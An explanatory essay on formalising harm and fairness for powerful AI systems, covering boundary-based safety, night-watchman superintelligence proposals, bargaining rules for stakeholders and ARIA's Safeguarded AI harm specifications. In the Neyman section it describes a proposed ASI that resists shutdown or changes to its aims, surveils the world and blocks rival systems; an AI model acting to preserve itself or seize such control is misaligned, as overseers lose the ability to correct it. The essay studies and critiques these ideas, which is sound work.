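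Comparing with inaction can also excuse too much. If two AI systems each fly a drone into the same man at the same moment, and either drone would have killed him, then each system's counterfactual impact is zero because he would have died without it. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) argues instead that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off, measured against a historical baseline. The man was alive before the drones arrived, so both systems harmed him, provided that each drone counts as a cause of his death. However, a purely historical baseline could excuse a system that stopped a vaccine from reaching someone, because that person would be no worse off than before.

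### A night watchman that protects aggressors too

*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes August 2022 posts in which Dalrymple describes a long-term plan for an AI system that prevents violations, a "night watchman singleton" for the time after the acute risk period. A singleton is Nick Bostrom's term for a single agency with ultimate control over the world. Its only job would be to guarantee a baseline of security to its citizens, who might include AI systems. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the night watchman would make sure these systems couldn't go to war. Dalrymple acknowledges that everything is lost if the night watchman ever fails.

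The phrase comes from Nozick. His minimal state only protects the rights of life, liberty, property and contract, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. Dalrymple's version also guarantees access to natural resources. If private owners already hold all the farmland, the state may have to take some from them to meet that guarantee. For Nozick, forcing one person to contribute to another's welfare violates the contributor's rights, so the two halves of Dalrymple's score can conflict.

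The night watchman would protect aggressors' boundaries as well as everyone else's, which is more demanding than ordinary policing. If shooting an attacker is as serious as the assault it prevents, the worst-off citizen's score is the same either way, so the night watchman gains nothing by shooting. It needs gentler methods, such as jamming the gun. In February 2023 Dalrymple wrote that the night watchman should be able to threaten force credibly, although perhaps it should only defend boundaries. But once an assault is over, punishing the attacker only adds another violation, so a system designed to minimize violations has no reason to do it. Threats of retaliation won't deter an attacker who understands this unless the system has committed itself in advance to carrying them out.

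Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture draft combines restraint and prevention in sequence. For a fixed period after deployment, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the counterfactual impact of its own actions would affect its scores. Afterwards, everyone's violations would count. This makes sense because a system that is still building its infrastructure can't stop every assault in the world, so no policy could keep the scores near zero if they included everyone's violations. But it means that whether the system should act to stop a massacre could depend on a single day's difference in timing.

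The change would also affect what counts as an omission. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Dalrymple said that withholding a cure from a dying person is not a violation. Someone asked whether this was still true if the disease was about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it. It is still true for a system that only has to refrain from violations itself. A night watchman that had to prevent every violation would have to provide the cure, and might also have to run vaccination campaigns.

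### Stronger defences instead of a guardian

In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Lakin disagreed with asking an AI system to minimise violations, without explaining why, and promised an alternative in another post. The closest to that alternative is *Protecting agent boundaries* (January 2024), which starts with an example in which someone stabs a cat with a sword. Three things had to happen: there was a sword, it met the cat, and the cat couldn't dodge or resist it. Preventing any one of them would have saved the cat.

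Human societies can remove threats by restricting access to weapons, and avoid collisions by using traffic lights, police and a commitment to retaliate. Lakin calls the AI versions of both "obvious/boring" and focuses on strengthening the potential victim. People could have AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages, check contracts and negotiate for them. They could also have stronger encryption, faster vaccines and machines that print antibodies at home.

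This protects people without putting one system in charge, but a commenter worried that people would use such defences to attack, as they have with almost all weapons. Lakin shared the worry. Encryption is an exception, since encrypting your own files better doesn't help you open anyone else's, but Lakin wasn't sure whether any physical defence is like this. Lakin did think that physical defence has the advantage when enough of society coordinates. The commenter replied that armour works only up to a certain impact energy, and that mutually assured destruction might be the only lasting defence.

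Defences are also vulnerable to repeated attacks. A filter that stops 99% of manipulative messages has about a 40% chance of letting through at least one of 50, and an AI system can easily send 50. Strong encryption can make the chance of a successful guess negligible, but nobody knows how to give a mind similar protection. Defences that people operate themselves also do little for babies or for anyone who can't afford them.

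Another commenter, on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, favoured many isolated AI systems with narrow tasks over one powerful system with continuous memory. If the powerful system achieved ten times as much with the same resources, defenders who used isolated systems would need ten times the resources of an attacker who used a powerful one. The commenter guessed that the real advantage was less than a factor of two. Whether a single guardian is needed depends partly on the size of this advantage, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence for a figure.

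Lakin also claims that preserving an agent's boundary is necessary for its safety. A bacterium survives only if its membrane does, and a nation is sovereign only if nobody invades it. The claim is convincing for the complete destruction of a boundary, but less so for individual crossings. A surgeon's cut may make a patient safer, and a person injected with harmless saline against their will is still safe. If the claim is true, it also supports preventing violations over merely refraining from them, because an AI system that only refrains does not preserve people's boundaries when somebody else attacks them.

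Most objections in the comments on both posts concern whether preserving boundaries is sufficient. The main objections to *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* were that people can be harmed without having their membranes pierced, that no precise definition would work, and that a clever attacker would find a way around it. One commenter added that it isn't immoral to pierce the membranes of enemies, and that a military AI system should be able to kill when its operators have the authority to order this. This would exempt the systems most likely to violate boundaries on purpose. On *Protecting agent boundaries*, someone pointed out that an AI system could wipe out humanity by blocking out the sun. Lakin replied that this could count as a violation, but didn't say whose boundary it would cross or how.

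### Neyman's superintelligent night watchman

In July 2025 Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, published a more detailed proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Neyman learned only after writing it that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had discussed a very similar idea in 2022. Neyman assumes that researchers have basically solved alignment but that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and may go to war. A jointly built night watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty between them.

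Its purpose would be narrow. It would stop invasions, genocides and bioterrorism but leave individual murders to national police, so the five assaults in the village would not concern it. Even so, it would need considerable power over everyone else:

- It would watch the world closely enough to detect a planned invasion or an engineered virus.
- It would block the training of rival superintelligences, or audit them to make sure they couldn't interfere with its work.
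- It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance.
- It would keep improving itself, perhaps with money it earned in the world economy, so that other people's AI systems could safely become more capable too.

Neyman expects that the night watchman would rarely need force. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed. If Russia invaded anyway, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. This would satisfy Dalrymple's demand to protect aggressors too, but only if the night watchman were so much more capable than every army that it could stop an invasion without hurting anyone.

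Commenters debated surveillance at length. One suggested using AI investigators to search for self-replicating weapons, then erasing everything from their memories except the official report, which can't be done with human inspectors. Another replied that nobody would trust a government's promise to search only for weapons, and that later governments would be tempted to use the powers for other purposes. Laboratories could agree to inspect one another, but this wouldn't help if anyone could make the weapon cheaply at home.

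### Power that the guardian never uses

Suppose the night watchman runs for a century without crossing anyone's boundary, and every citizen's violation score is zero. Those citizens may still be unfree according to republican political theory, a tradition that the philosopher Philip Pettit helped revive. Republicans define freedom as the absence of domination, or not being subject to someone else's uncontrolled power to interfere. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. The slave is still dominated because the master could start giving orders at any time.

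Infiltration doesn't measure a guardian's unused power to overpower people, because no information enters anyone until the guardian acts. Channel capacity comes closer to measuring it, because it reflects how exposed a boundary is even if nothing ever crosses it. But a limit on capacity would forbid a guardian from having this power, and a night watchman needs it.

Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that republicans object only to uncontrolled power. Courts can send people to prison, for example, but laws and appeals control them. A guardian that provably followed public rules might dominate people less than a government does, and much less than the armed groups it would keep in check. The question is then who controls the rules. Neyman suggests requiring a consensus of the world's major powers to change the guardian's duties or retire it. Citizens of smaller countries would have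 no say, and one major power could block a change that everybody else wanted.

Several commenters made the same objection in less philosophical terms. One described a global entity with a monopoly on violence as close to global authoritarianism, and preferred a future that emphasised freedom and faster progress on defensive technologies. This commenter was open to being convinced by a version with several night watchmen, preferably in separate territories that people could move between freely. Another couldn't believe that a system could be in charge of the world and still interfere little. Neyman answers that the night watchman would be temporary and would prevent any group from locking in its power. But this relies on the night watchman to judge when any concentration of power, including its own, is dangerous.

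### Would rival powers agree to it?

The scope of "keeping the peace" is hard to define even for invasions. A commenter asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government began killing an ethnic minority that then tried to secede. Neyman accepts that a treaty might have to contain an exception for Taiwan. A panel of people could resolve the remaining ambiguities, or the system could simulate a panel and follow its verdict. An exception for Taiwan would be comparable to the US Constitution's compromise on the slave trade, which was made because the states wanted a union. Rivals can reach agreement through such compromises, but they may do so at the expense of people who have no part in the negotiations.

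Other readers doubted that governments would sign. Major powers might refuse to give up invasion as a last resort, and one commenter thought the treaty would fail because of some of the night watchman's extra duties, including preventing "underhanded" negotiation and stopping countries from claiming parts of space too early. Another asked why countries that wanted such commitments couldn't already make them, for example by threatening nuclear retaliation against anyone who broke them. A superintelligence might judge and enforce more impartially, but powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges.

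A more technical comment concerned negotiations between countries once the night watchman is in place. Countries would still have to negotiate over new technology, resources and perhaps a world government, and the outcome of any negotiation depends on what each side can do if the talks fail. At present, the last resort is war. If the night watchman bans war, countries will need a different fallback. On Earth this could be existing property rights, but nobody owns the rest of the galaxy, so that fallback wouldn't work there. A country that expected to do badly under the new arrangement might oppose the night watchman from the start, which would force the negotiators to settle these questions before building it.

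## Bargaining between stakeholders over a policy

When people choose a policy for a powerful AI system, it also matters what each side would get if talks failed. In the Open Agency Architecture, several policies might pass the formal check, and the stakeholders (the people or groups whose preferences count) would probably disagree about which one to deploy.

Dalrymple's draft, published under the name davidad, handles this disagreement in stages. An agenda-setting system helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. The learning algorithm then produces a menu of policies by searching under many weightings of the stakeholders' aims. A program called the bargaining solver calculates each policy's utility to each stakeholder and picks a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making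 another worse off. Finally, the stakeholders read reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it. Dalrymple suggests deciding by a weighted majority vote, or by any procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

The final vote is meant to establish whether the policy is ready, but a majority could also use it to reopen the negotiation. If three stakeholders with equal votes have a gain of 9 to share, an even split gives them 3 each. Two of them could keep voting no until they got 4.5 each and the third got nothing. The vote would therefore need rules to prevent this.

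Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. When two parties divide a fixed amount, every division that uses all of it is Pareto-optimal, including one that gives everything to one party. The draft does not specify which Pareto-optimal point the solver should choose.

### Two ways to pick a point

Suppose the towns of Ashby and Barton are planning a joint scheme that would supply 10 million litres of water a day. Barton's pipes can carry at most 6 million. Let u1 and u2 be the amounts that Ashby and Barton get, in millions of litres, and suppose that each town's utility equals its amount. The possible outcomes satisfy

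u1 + u2 ≤ 10 and u2 ≤ 6,

with neither amount below zero. If the talks fail, nobody builds the scheme and neither town gets any extra water, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point (d1, d2):

(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2).

For the two towns this gives (5, 5), with a product of 25. The nearby division (6, 4) has a product of only 24.

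Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The parties don't settle for an outcome if another would be better for both. If the possible outcomes look the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility. The units used to measure each party's utility don't affect the outcome. Finally, under independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome they agree on.

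These conditions are enough to solve the example without calculating any products. If Barton had wider pipes, the only limit would be u1 + u2 ≤ 10, which treats the towns alike, so they would agree on (5, 5). The narrow pipes remove only outcomes that give Barton more than 6, so (5, 5) is still available and remains the solution. Nash's general proof works in much the same way, after rescaling the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gives both parties the same number.

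Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Ashby could gain at most 10 and Barton at most 6, so each town gets 10/16 of its maximum, which is (6.25, 3.75). Barton's narrow pipes reduce its share by 1.25 million litres a day, although they could easily carry the 5 million it would get under Nash's rule.

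The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differs from Nash's by replacing the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that a party not end up worse off when its options improve and the other party's best possible result stays the same. A party's options improve if it can get at least as much as before, whatever the other party gets.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two parties can reach (10, 0), (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and anything in between, and Nash's rule picks (7.5, 7.5). An invention then makes (10, 7) possible. The second party's options have improved, but Nash's rule now picks (10, 7), so that party loses 0.5. In the new situation, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party about 7.7.

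The philosophy paper *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) also argues against the independence axiom while considering what bargaining theory can contribute to principles of justice. But independence has a practical advantage for a bargaining solver. If the engineers designed wider pipes for Barton, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise Barton's share from 3.75 to 5, even if nobody used the extra capacity. A stakeholder could exploit this by getting the policy search to find extreme policies in its favour that nobody intended to deploy.

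The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also needs to be modified when there are more than two parties. Suppose a third town could have up to 10 million litres from a separate source, and that Barton now has the wider pipes. Each town's maximum is 10, and the largest fraction of its maximum that every town can get at once is one half, so the rule gives (5, 5, 5). This isn't Pareto-optimal, because the third town could have 10 without taking anything from its neighbours. Nash's rule, extended to a product of three gains, gives (5, 5, 10).

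Both rules rely on being able to mix policies. Suppose the search finds only two useful ones, (10, 0) and (4, 6). Choosing the second with probability 5/6 gives each town 5 on average, and choosing it with probability 5/8 gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky result. Dalrymple's draft lets the solver draw lots for this using drand, a public source of random numbers that anyone can check. But in the first lottery, Barton has a one in six chance of getting no water at all. This may be acceptable if the towns draw lots every day, but less so if they draw once for the next thirty years.

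### What a threat is worth

Suppose some of the scheme's water would come from an unused spring on Barton's land. Ashby announces that if the talks fail, it will seize the spring and pipe out 4 million litres a day for itself. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Nash's rule splits the remaining 6 million litres equally, so the result is (7, 3). Ashby gains 2 million litres a day from the threat without carrying it out.

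The threat doesn't have to benefit Ashby directly. If Ashby threatened only to wreck equipment worth 2 units of utility to Barton, the disagreement point would be (0, −2) and the result would be (6, 4).

In his 1950 model, Nash excluded such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This is a strong assumption about the world, and Critch argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that something has to make it true.

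His argument begins with the problem that game theory predicts very little when players meet repeatedly or can make binding commitments, because a huge number of outcomes can then be stable. Bargaining solutions narrow the choice to one outcome, but they need a fixed disagreement point, which utility theory doesn't supply. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so those preferences don't determine which outcome has zero utility.

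Critch points out that what parties get outside a negotiation often depends on what happened inside it, which makes the payoff from walking away an unreliable zero point for bargaining. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business meeting, for example, you might have them arrested instead of going home. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. The parties can treat the fallback as fixed only if something protects it, such as a home that both sides leave alone.

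Critch therefore suggests looking for protections that exist before the negotiation starts. A physically strong boundary gives each party somewhere to retreat with its resources. If the boundary is physically weak, a social convention may protect it. If there is no convention either, we can ask whether the parties, before knowing which side they would be on, would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries. In the example, respecting Barton's border makes Ashby's seizure inadmissible and returns the disagreement point to (0, 0).

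Boundaries look well suited to this role because the other party can check them. Barton can't observe how much Ashby's residents value water, but both towns can see a fence or a pump. For less visible boundaries, the parties could measure the flow of information once they agreed on the variables and probabilities.

A shared map helps only if the parties accept it. Suppose both towns claim the spring, and either could pump 4 million litres from it on its own. If the spring belongs to Ashby, Nash's rule gives (7, 3). If it belongs to Barton, the disagreement point is (0, 4) and the rule gives (4, 6) because of the narrow pipes. The border dispute is worth 3 million litres a day to each town, and the bargaining rule can't resolve it. Critch acknowledges that wars are often about where the boundaries will be. A commenter on his post suggested treating escalation as a series of bargains, each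 held behind tighter and less comfortable boundaries after the last one failed.

Respecting boundaries also doesn't make a bargain equal. If Ashby lawfully owns the spring, its fallback of 4 involves no threat, and it still gets 7. Boundaries protect Barton from theft, but they leave Ashby with whatever advantage it had when the talks began.

Critch's question about what the parties would have agreed in advance leads to a more speculative argument. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) considers civilisations that can never communicate but can still reason about which norms the others would reach by similar reasoning. He thinks getting consent before crossing a boundary is probably one of these norms. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, nor does he expect the norms to solve AI safety. One reviewer found the special role of boundaries somewhat plausible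 but far from clear, and said Critch had produced little compelling mathematics to support it. The reviewer added that agents with less to fear from others have less reason to accept the argument. This is a serious problem if the agent is a superintelligence.

### Vetoes and trade-offs

So far the towns have bargained only over water, but the scheme also needs a dam. Suppose Ashby would accept a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of the dam failing, Barton 1 in 10,000, and a village just below the dam 1 in a million. If these are hard limits, the dam must meet the village's standard, whatever it costs the other two, so the most cautious party can veto any riskier design.

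A village below a proposed dam has a good claim to a veto, since its residents would drown if the dam failed. But a stakeholder that simply prefers the status quo could also block the dam, by demanding a risk limit so low that no dam can meet it.

If the parties can trade their limits, the village might accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 in return for a flood wall. This makes agreement easier, but cautious parties tend to do worse in bargaining. Suppose Barton dislikes gambling with its water, and its utility is the square root of the amount it gets. It would prefer 3 million litres for certain to a coin toss between 10 million and nothing. Nash's rule maximises (10 − x) × √x, where x is Barton's share in millions of litres. This gives Barton only 3.3 million litres, instead of the 5 million it would get if it were neutral about risk. A stakeholder that was unusually afraid of an AI accident could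 do worse for the same reason, whereas a hard limit would let it decide the outcome.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study hard limits in detail. In their model, each stakeholder gives every option a score and accepts a lottery over the options if its average score reaches a personal minimum. In one of their examples, each of three options is unacceptable to somebody, but everybody accepts a lottery with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%:

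| Stakeholder | Score for option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Average in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Randomizing between options doesn't always help. If one stakeholder insists on at least a 60% chance of the first option and another on at least a 60% chance of the second, no lottery can satisfy both.

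The algorithms of Choo and colleagues find an acceptable lottery, or prove that none exists, by asking stakeholders only whether they would accept a proposed lottery. The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, because any one of them might refuse. When no lottery is acceptable to everyone, there is always a small group of stakeholders whose limits together rule out every lottery. With three options, for example, this group has at most three members. Negotiators would then know whom to talk to, or that they need better options.

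Averages suit cases like Choo and colleagues' example of a company that sends 90% of its users' requests to a powerful model and the rest to a safer one. They are less suitable for a single irreversible decision. In the table, stakeholder 3 accepts the lottery despite an 85% chance that it will select an option with a score of 0.2, which is below that stakeholder's minimum. If a score below the minimum meant a catastrophe, few people would regard the minimum as a hard limit. Changing the scores allows the model to represent stricter demands, but someone has to realise that the change is necessary.

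A compromise between vetoes and trades is to set the limit at the median of the stakeholders' preferred limits. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based procedures for choosing numerical thresholds because they limit the effect of outliers and strategic votes. For the dam, the median is Barton's 1 in 10,000. The village can't lower it by demanding 1 in a billion, and Ashby can't raise it by claiming not to care about safety. However, the village would have to accept a risk 100 times higher than it wanted.

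Dalrymple's design sets hard prohibitions first and lets stakeholders bargain over whatever remains. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who gets to turn a concern into a prohibition. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what their safety constraints exclude, who defined them, and whether they suppress some populations' views more than others'.

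### Who takes part, and with what weight

Kolly and Segerie say the plan replaces the technical problem of giving an AI system the right goals with a political bargain. They ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations or people from the future, and how anyone would represent them, weight them and measure their gains and losses. They hope most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first, but are unsure how robust the process would be.

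The answers can matter more than the choice between bargaining rules. If North Ashby and South Ashby count as separate stakeholders, Nash's rule gives each a third of the water. Ashby's total rises from 5 million litres to 6.7 million, even though nothing else has changed.

We can prevent this by weighting by population, which means raising each town's gain to the power of its population share before multiplying. If Ashby has 90,000 residents and Barton has 10,000, Ashby gets 9 million litres and Barton gets 1 million, no matter how the planners divide Ashby. This treats residents equally, but it leaves small groups with little. That might seem reasonable for sharing water, but less so for deciding whether an AI system may use a minority's sacred land.

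Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public, but they leave open how to identify the stakeholders in a particular decision and how much weight to give each. They suggest setting the weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. This seems sensible, though someone would first have to decide who sits on the council.

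Measuring gains and losses is difficult because there is no common unit of utility. Nash's rule avoids the problem, since multiplying all of one party's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change the result. For the same reason, the result doesn't depend on how badly each party needs the water. If Barton's residents need it to survive and Ashby's want it for swimming pools, the rule still gives (5, 5), provided each town's utility is proportional to the amount it gets. Adding up utilities would favour Barton, but it would also reward any town that exaggerated its needs.

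Another approach is to let the parties pay each other. In the comments on Part 1, Wentworth pointed out that this doesn't require comparing people's happiness, only that the value of money to each party is roughly proportional to the amount. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, replied that this fails when the stakes are very large, such as when superintelligences decide how to use the universe's resources. Wentworth thought the method could probably be extended to such cases but had not looked into it.

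Nash assumes that each party fully knows the other's preferences, so misreporting is a separate problem. The cautious version of Barton could raise its share from 3.3 to 5 by hiding its dislike of risk. It could also invent a better fallback, such as another supplier offering 2 million litres, which would change the disagreement point to (0, 2) and the result of Nash's rule to (4, 6). Ashby can check the second claim by asking to see the contract or the well. Checkable boundaries therefore help more in establishing what a party would have without an agreement than in establishing what it wants.

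People who are absent get nothing from a bargain unless one of the parties cares about them or a rule protects them. For future people, even the disagreement point is hard to define, because they can't leave the talks, they have no current situation to return to, and the policy may affect whether they are born at all. Giving them a representative raises the question of weight again. At roughly today's birth rate, about 80 billion people will be born over the next six centuries, compared with about 8 billion alive now. Weighting by numbers would give these future people about 91% of the say, so their representative would effectively decide everything. Counting them as one stakeholder among many would give them a small share, which would also be hard to justify.

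### ARIA's call and a proportional veto

In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for work on these questions. The money was for two to six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences, for up to 18 months. ARIA planned a further £1 million for evaluating the systems' effects on society, with a separate call expected around late 2026.

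One open problem in the call was to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences. ARIA suggested combining the stakeholders' specifications, each stating what a system should achieve and avoid, into one function that scores trajectories. It also suggested using reinforcement learning to explore the Pareto-optimal policies and find the one that implements a bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps. Both approaches would fill in parts of Dalrymple's bargaining solver. The call also asked for ways to determine what level of risk a society accepts, using curves that show how often accidents with a given number of deaths may happen, as regulators do for nuclear power.

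*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which ARIA cited, argues that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions, is well suited to handling conflicting human input to AI systems.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams that received funding:

| Lead | Subject |
|---|---|
| Markus Brill (University of Warwick) | Combining people's safety preferences by means of social choice theory |
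| Aviv Ovadya (AI & Democracy Foundation) | Deliberation about specifications for AI systems |
| Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI) | AI systems that follow the law |
| Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe (University of Birmingham) with Yang Zhang (CISPA) | Verifying that an AI system is safe while preserving privacy |
| Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe (Meaning Alignment Institute) | Building a research field around better formal models of society |
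| Alex Petropoulos (Centre for Future Generations) | Using AI to help govern the organisations that develop advanced AI |

Brill's project is the closest to the call's text on bargaining. Its team includes Paul Goldberg, who co-wrote the work on unanimously acceptable lotteries, and Niclas Boehmer, who co-wrote the paper that recommends medians.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), written with funding from this project, develops a theory of "collective consent". Each voter scores every option and states which ones are acceptable. A rule then determines which options society consents to, which could be all or none. Somebody else later chooses among these, whereas a bargaining solver would select a single policy itself.

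Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available. To protect minorities, they adapt a proportional veto that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Roughly, a group with 30% of the voters can block the 30% of options it likes least. Voters can't help block an option they have called acceptable. For example, with 100 voters and ten policies, 30 voters can block any policy that they all find unacceptable and all rank below the same eight others.

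This protects minorities but can let through very unpopular options, because people who dislike a policy may not agree on what they prefer to it. Dong and colleagues propose an "approval-weighted" version, in which a group's veto power grows as fewer voters accept the policy. If the other 70 voters all accept it, the group's veto covers 30/70, or about 43%, of the menu, so its members can block the policy by all ranking it below the same six others. If only 40 voters accept it, they need only rank it below the same three. A majority of voters can always block a policy they find unacceptable.

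Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. The one closest to AI policy contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. The others contain nine surveys from political elections, 60 cases about who should get a donated kidney, 60 about how self-driving cars should behave, and 600 artificial elections.

In 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, a simple majority rule allowed at least one option that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52 of the AI cases and every political, kidney and self-driving case, the proportional veto allowed an option that fewer than half of the voters accepted. The approval-weighted version allowed neither kind of option in any dataset, as the theory guarantees.

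The method still often allowed options that some voters rejected, even when everybody accepted another. Dong and colleagues fix this by adding a step that compares the remaining options in pairs, and they prove that the combination keeps the other two guarantees. But on the kidney data, the extra step usually left only about one option out of 100, leaving little to bargain over.

These results show that minority protection and majority support can go together, at least when the list of options is short and voters are assumed to be honest. Dong and colleagues leave strategic voting for later work. Nobody in the tests had to judge a formal specification or a policy with thousands of possible consequences.

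The veto also doesn't protect individuals. With 100 voters and fewer than 100 policies, one person can't block a policy that everyone else accepts, even if that policy would kill them. A ban on boundary violations would have to exclude such policies before the vote.

The choice of policies on the menu also matters, because a group can block only a share of them. Suppose 100 voters consider ten policies, one of which would harm a minority of 30, and the other 70 voters accept all ten. Under the approval-weighted rule, the minority can block the harmful policy. If the policy search then adds 90 slight variations of that policy, and the minority all rank the harmful policies in the same order, they can block only the 42 they like least. The other 49 remain unblocked. To prevent this, someone would have to merge near-identical policies before the vote and decide how similar two policies must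 be to count as one.

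## Harm specifications in the Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

Before stakeholders can bargain over how much harm to accept, somebody has to define harm. In 2022 Dalrymple hoped to do this with boundaries. The thesis that Dalrymple wrote for the Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024 instead compares two courses of events, one in which an AI system acts and one in which it does nothing. ARIA's document gives this example of a specification:

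E over ω ∼ Ω of [ ∃v : V, Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

There must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The terms are:

- ω is one complete setting of everything that the AI system doesn't control and nobody knows in advance, such as the weather and equipment faults. Ω is the set of all such settings, with their probabilities.
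- WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) is the trajectory that follows if the AI system fills S, the controller's place in the model, and the unknowns take the values in ω. With DoNothing in that place, it is the trajectory that follows if the system stays idle.
- Harmed(v) is true of a trajectory if the individual v comes to harm in it, and false otherwise.
- ∃v : V means that the statement is true of at least one individual in V, the group that counts. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
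- E is the average over all settings of the unknowns. The statement in brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so its average is the probability that it is true.

Both trajectories use the same ω, so they differ only in what the AI system does and what follows from that. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a storm in which lightning injures a hiker, whatever the system does. With the same unknowns, the storm happens in both trajectories or in neither, so the injury never counts against the system. If the weather were drawn separately for each trajectory, the hiker would be injured in only the first with probability 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, which is 99 times the limit even though the system had no effect on the storm.

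Holding the unknowns fixed doesn't remove luck altogether. Under the formula, the new crime victims in the earlier example would still count as harmed by the reservoir. So would anyone born because of the project who later comes to harm, unless the definition of "Harmed" deals separately with people who exist in only one of the trajectories.

The example averages over a single probability distribution. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple asks for a bound that holds for all of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which is closer to the worst-case rule for credal sets. Ordinary testing can't establish such a bound because it covers only finitely many cases.

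### An AI system that prevents harm but fails the test

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios, with at most one possible victim in each. Someone is harmed in 20 of them if the AI system does nothing and in 5 if it acts. In 2 of those 5, the victim would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing.

| What happens | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Harm whether or not the system acts | 3 |
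| Harm only if it does nothing | 17 |
| Harm only if it acts | 2 |
| No harm in either case | 9,978 |

The formula uses only the third row. The probability there is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit, so the system fails even though it would reduce the number of harmful scenarios by three quarters. Even one such scenario would be too many, because the probability must be strictly below 1 in 10,000.

Whether this verdict is right depends on who bears the new risk. Suppose the scenarios are possible futures for one patient, and the system chooses her treatment. The treatment cuts her risk from 20 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, so she would have good reason to want it, but the test would rule it out. Now suppose the system manages a chemical plant, and the 17 people it saves are workers while the 2 it harms are neighbours who gain nothing from the plant. Refusing is easier to defend here because, as Nozick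 argued in support of side constraints, a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another.

The formula can't distinguish these cases because it evaluates each scenario separately and doesn't add up one person's risk across scenarios. A specification that required no one's total risk to increase would allow the treatment and still protect the neighbours. It would be harder to check, since the verifier would need a separate bound for each person.

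Dalrymple offers the formula only as an example, so stakeholders could choose a different limit or comparison. Under the thesis, people would also decide separately on each deployment, checking that its expected benefits exceed the risks. The system in the example would probably pass that check, but it would still fail if the harm limit also applied.

The formula also gives the same weight to a scenario in which the system injures one person as to one in which it kills a million. A limit of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for an injury but far too lax for a catastrophe, so a general specification would need stricter limits for worse outcomes. The limits would also have to account for repeated use, since small risks add up over many deployments.

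### What counts as "harmed"?

Neither the 2024 thesis nor its replacement, version 2.0 of May 2026, uses the concept of an agent's boundary, and neither gives a reason for leaving it out. The 2024 thesis leaves the definition of "Harmed" to the people working on each application, who write it in the same mathematical language that describes how the world changes.

Dalrymple may have left boundaries out to avoid fixing in advance what kinds of things a world model contains. The thesis quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that researchers shouldn't build their own simple ideas about the world into AI systems, because the world's complexity is endless. The programme therefore set out to develop a language for writing many kinds of models. A built-in concept of a boundary, which Dalrymple had earlier considered, would have fitted this aim less well.

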